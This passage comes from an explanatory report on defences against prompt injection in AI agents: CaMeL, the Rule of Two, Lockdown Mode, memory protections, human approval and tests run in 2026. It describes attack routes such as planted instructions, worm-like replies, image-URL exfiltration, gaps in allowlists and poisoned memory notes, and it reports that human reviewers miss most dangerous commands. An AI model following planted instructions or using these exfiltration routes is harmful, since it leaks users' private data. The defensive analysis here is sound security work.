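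CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), adds a check on the data itself. Its planning model writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL. The software that runs the program labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, the software enforces security rules based on these labels (*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, 2025).

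Suppose the planted text names a salary spreadsheet that only the finance team may read. A rule could allow the system to send a file only to people who may read it. Dana isn't on the finance team, so the software would not send her the spreadsheet. The attacker's wording would not affect this decision, because no language model makes it.

The rules still allow harm within Dana's permissions. If she may read both the current price list and last year's, the planted text could cause the assistant to send the old one. The rules also depend on accurate records of who may read each file. If the company marks every file as open to its clients, the check won't protect any of the files.

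A permitted message can also carry the attack to someone else. Beurer-Kellner et al. warn that a reply drafted by the second model could contain further injected instructions aimed at the user's colleagues. Rules about who may read the reply wouldn't stop this if the colleagues are supposed to receive it. A company could therefore prevent its own assistant from following injected instructions and still pass a worm on to a less protected assistant.

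*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the injections in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents, with comparable task performance. Tests by Nasr and colleagues show that results from a fixed set of attacks are weak evidence for a filter. Such results are better evidence for CaMeL, because its rules don't depend on recognising an attack. An attacker would need to find a gap in the rules or an error in the software, and a fixed set of injections may not test for either.

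None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked separates planning from untrusted data in this way, so their results aren't evidence against CaMeL. Five of the paper's 14 authors also worked on CaMeL, so they have some reason to favour its approach.

### How much usefulness these designs cost

Brodt and colleagues judge that using separate models greatly reduces usability. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect little loss for an email and calendar assistant, because the steps it should take rarely depend on what an email contains. Both views can be right, since the loss depends on the task. Sending Dana a file takes the same steps whatever her email says, but the steps for "do whatever this email asks" come from the email itself, so a system that doesn't accept steps from the email can't carry out that request.

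The loss is clearer for an agent that answers questions from a database. If the system hides a query's results from the model, the model can't judge whether they answer the question or whether to try another query.

The other designs that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe suit narrower jobs.

- The agent chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. This suits a customer service assistant that only directs people to the right page, but the agent couldn't find out which file Dana wants.
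- A separate model reads each document and returns only a yes or no, for example on whether a file is an invoice. A malicious file can get itself wrongly included, but it can't affect decisions about other files.
- The system removes the user's request from the context before the model writes its answer. This helps when the user is the attacker or has pasted in an attacker's text, but it doesn't protect against Dana's email.

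EchoLeak shows why a developer has to restrict the agent's answers as well as its tools. The stolen data left through the web address of an image in the agent's answer, so a plan that ended with "answer the user" would have allowed the leak.

### The Rule of Two

Developers and users can also limit what an agent can access. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) advises against ever combining private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Willison notes that vendors have usually fixed reported leaks by blocking the way out, but they can't do this for a user who connects tools from different sources. A single tool can also provide all three. A tool for the code-sharing site GitHub, for example, could read public reports written by anyone, read private projects and publish changes.

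This advice covers only data theft. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends it to other harm, such as deleting files or making payments. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something outside itself or communicate externally.

Under the rule, the email assistant must read messages only from trusted senders, work without access to private data, or send messages only to trusted recipients. In the last case, it can also write to others if a person approves the draft.

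Meta allows two exceptions. An agent can have all three properties if it operates under human supervision or another reliable check. An agent can also change its access during a session. For example, it might browse the web without access to private data, then lose its outside connection before it opens internal files. The switch has to be one-way because the context may still contain a planted instruction. If the agent regained its connection, it could send those files to the attacker.

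Willison called the rule the best practical advice available but objected to one of the combinations it allows. Meta's diagram originally labelled the overlap between untrusted input and the ability to change things "safe", even though an agent can do damage without seeing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg of Meta replied that access to any important system counts as sensitive, so an agent without such access can change only things that don't matter, such as files in an isolated test environment. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

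The reply answers the objection, but it requires the developer to know which systems matter. The agent that sorted Cline's problem reports had few permissions of its own, so a developer might have decided it had no sensitive access and overlooked the temporary files it shared with the publishing process.

Developers who apply the rule one session at a time can also miss a chain that crosses sessions. Suppose an agent reads web pages on Monday and saves notes, without access to private data. On Tuesday it opens the notes and internal files, and sends emails. Each session seems to have only two of the properties, but an instruction planted in the notes would bring all three together. The same could happen if one agent reads the web and another reads its reports. To prevent this, developers would have to treat notes and reports as untrusted if any untrusted text went into them.

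### Closing the ways out

Cutting off outside communication is often the least disruptive way to satisfy either rule. In June 2026, OpenAI began offering Lockdown Mode, which limits ChatGPT's outbound requests. According to Willison, OpenAI says the mode is meant to stop the last stage of data theft and doesn't keep planted instructions out of what ChatGPT reads. Those instructions can still make an answer wrong.

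Willison likes Lockdown Mode because fixed rules enforce it, so an attacker can't get around those rules by manipulating a model. He also infers that ChatGPT's ordinary settings don't protect reliably against a determined attempt to steal data. Stuckey says the mode is for people at higher risk, who may accept the loss of some features.

A fixed rule can still have gaps. Willison describes several products that limited which addresses an agent could contact but left the attacker a way to get data out.

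| Product | Limit on outside requests | Gap that researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce Agentforce | Images from approved sites only | One approved web address had expired, and anyone could buy it |
| Google Antigravity | Approved sites only | The default list included a service that records the requests it receives |
| Claude Cowork | Approved sites only | The list included Anthropic's own service, where an attacker could have an account |
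| Claude's web tool | Addresses from the user or a search | The tool also followed links on pages it had already opened |

In the last case, the researcher used the choice of links to reveal a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

These gaps were errors in specific rules, so developers could correct them once someone found them. That makes them easier to fix than a model's general tendency to follow instructions. But a company can't assume that a list of approved sites stops data from leaving. It also has to check what an outsider can do on each site.

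### Protecting memory

A defender can try to keep planted instructions out of an agent's memory or remove them later. One defence Brodt and colleagues list is to require the user's approval before the agent saves anything to long-term memory. An attacker would then have to get the text past a person as well as the model. This defence needs little upkeep, but it depends on the user noticing that a note is harmful, and a note such as "Send invoices to the new accounts address" may look useful.

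Regular memory resets can limit an attack even if nobody has recognised it. If an instruction in memory works in 5% of the sessions in which the agent reads it, the chance that it works at least once is 64% over 20 sessions, but only 23% if the system clears the memory after five. A reset also deletes legitimate memories, and its benefit is only temporary if the agent rereads the same poisoned web page. Brodt and colleagues therefore class resets as a way of limiting harm after a compromise.

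Neither measure removes planted text from the documents and emails an agent searches. Brodt and colleagues suggest filtering text before it enters the store or the model's context, which has little effect on usability but needs constant updating. They also describe a system that searches two indexes, one for safety-critical instructions and one for general documents. An attacker who can write only to the general documents can't replace those instructions, though planted text may still reach the model from the general index.

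A less disruptive approach might be to label each note in the agent's memory with its source, as CaMeL does for the values in a plan. The agent could still use a note that came from a web page, but the software would not let that note determine who receives a file. This would work only if the labels stayed attached when the agent summarised or combined its notes.

### How reliable is human approval?

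Many of these designs rely on a person when a fixed rule would be too strict. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm important actions, but they warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe ones. Reviewing an email draft is fairly easy on a computer and much harder through a voice assistant. Even a careful user could miss data hidden in characters that the screen doesn't display.

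Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports a test of how well people block dangerous commands. The company gave 1,053 paid testers a session with Claude Code and replaced one routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The command was displayed but never ran, so approving it did no damage.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, since most testers approved the command even after few requests. Some may not have understood the command, and others may have trusted the agent.

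This weakens the exception in the Rule of Two that allows an agent to have all three properties under human supervision, because the supervisor might approve most of the agent's harmful actions. Approval may work better for rare decisions that a person understands, such as sending a contract to an unfamiliar address. The experiment didn't measure this difference because it tested only commands in a coding session.

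Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which an automated check replaces most requests for the user's approval. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers blocked only 6 commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring both to approve would have stopped 943, an increase of less than one percentage point over auto mode alone. Anthropic designed both the product and the test and had a commercial interest in the result.

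The experiment tested only one stage, the decision to allow a dangerous command. It didn't test whether planted text could lead the agent to propose that command. An attacker might also choose a less obviously dangerous command, which could be harder for both people and auto mode to recognise.

### Tests of a combined defence in 2026

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection in 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. According to Willison, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The filters did much worse against adaptive attacks in 2025. One Anthropic employee suggested that the company should have described the result as "defeating the lethal trifecta".

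If all 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. But attempts at the same scenario probably resemble one another, and treating each of the 72 scenarios as one independent test raises the limit to about 4%. Both limits apply only to attacks like those in the test, and an attacker can look for a different kind.

The test appears to cover a whole attack within the agent, from the planted text to its result, but readers can't tell from the single figure where each attempt failed. The model may have ignored the instruction, or auto mode may have blocked the action that followed. Developers would need separate rates for the model and auto mode to know how much protection remains if one of them fails.

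Willison wants more independent confirmation. He gives the example of a software package with instructions for the agent to run a second package before testing the code. Such requests are normal in programming, and he doubts that auto mode could detect when the second package steals data. In Forever Security's tests, a planted file redirected Claude Code's requests about half the time. This doesn't contradict the result of zero, because the two tests used different attacks and may have used different settings, but the result of zero may not hold for every kind of planted file.

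mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security blog, noted that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI still believed prompt injection could be fixed, and welcomed Meta's firm limits on access. The results from 2026 make that belief more plausible than it was, but Willison has drawn the opposite practical lesson. He plans to work harder on running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm if an attack succeeds.
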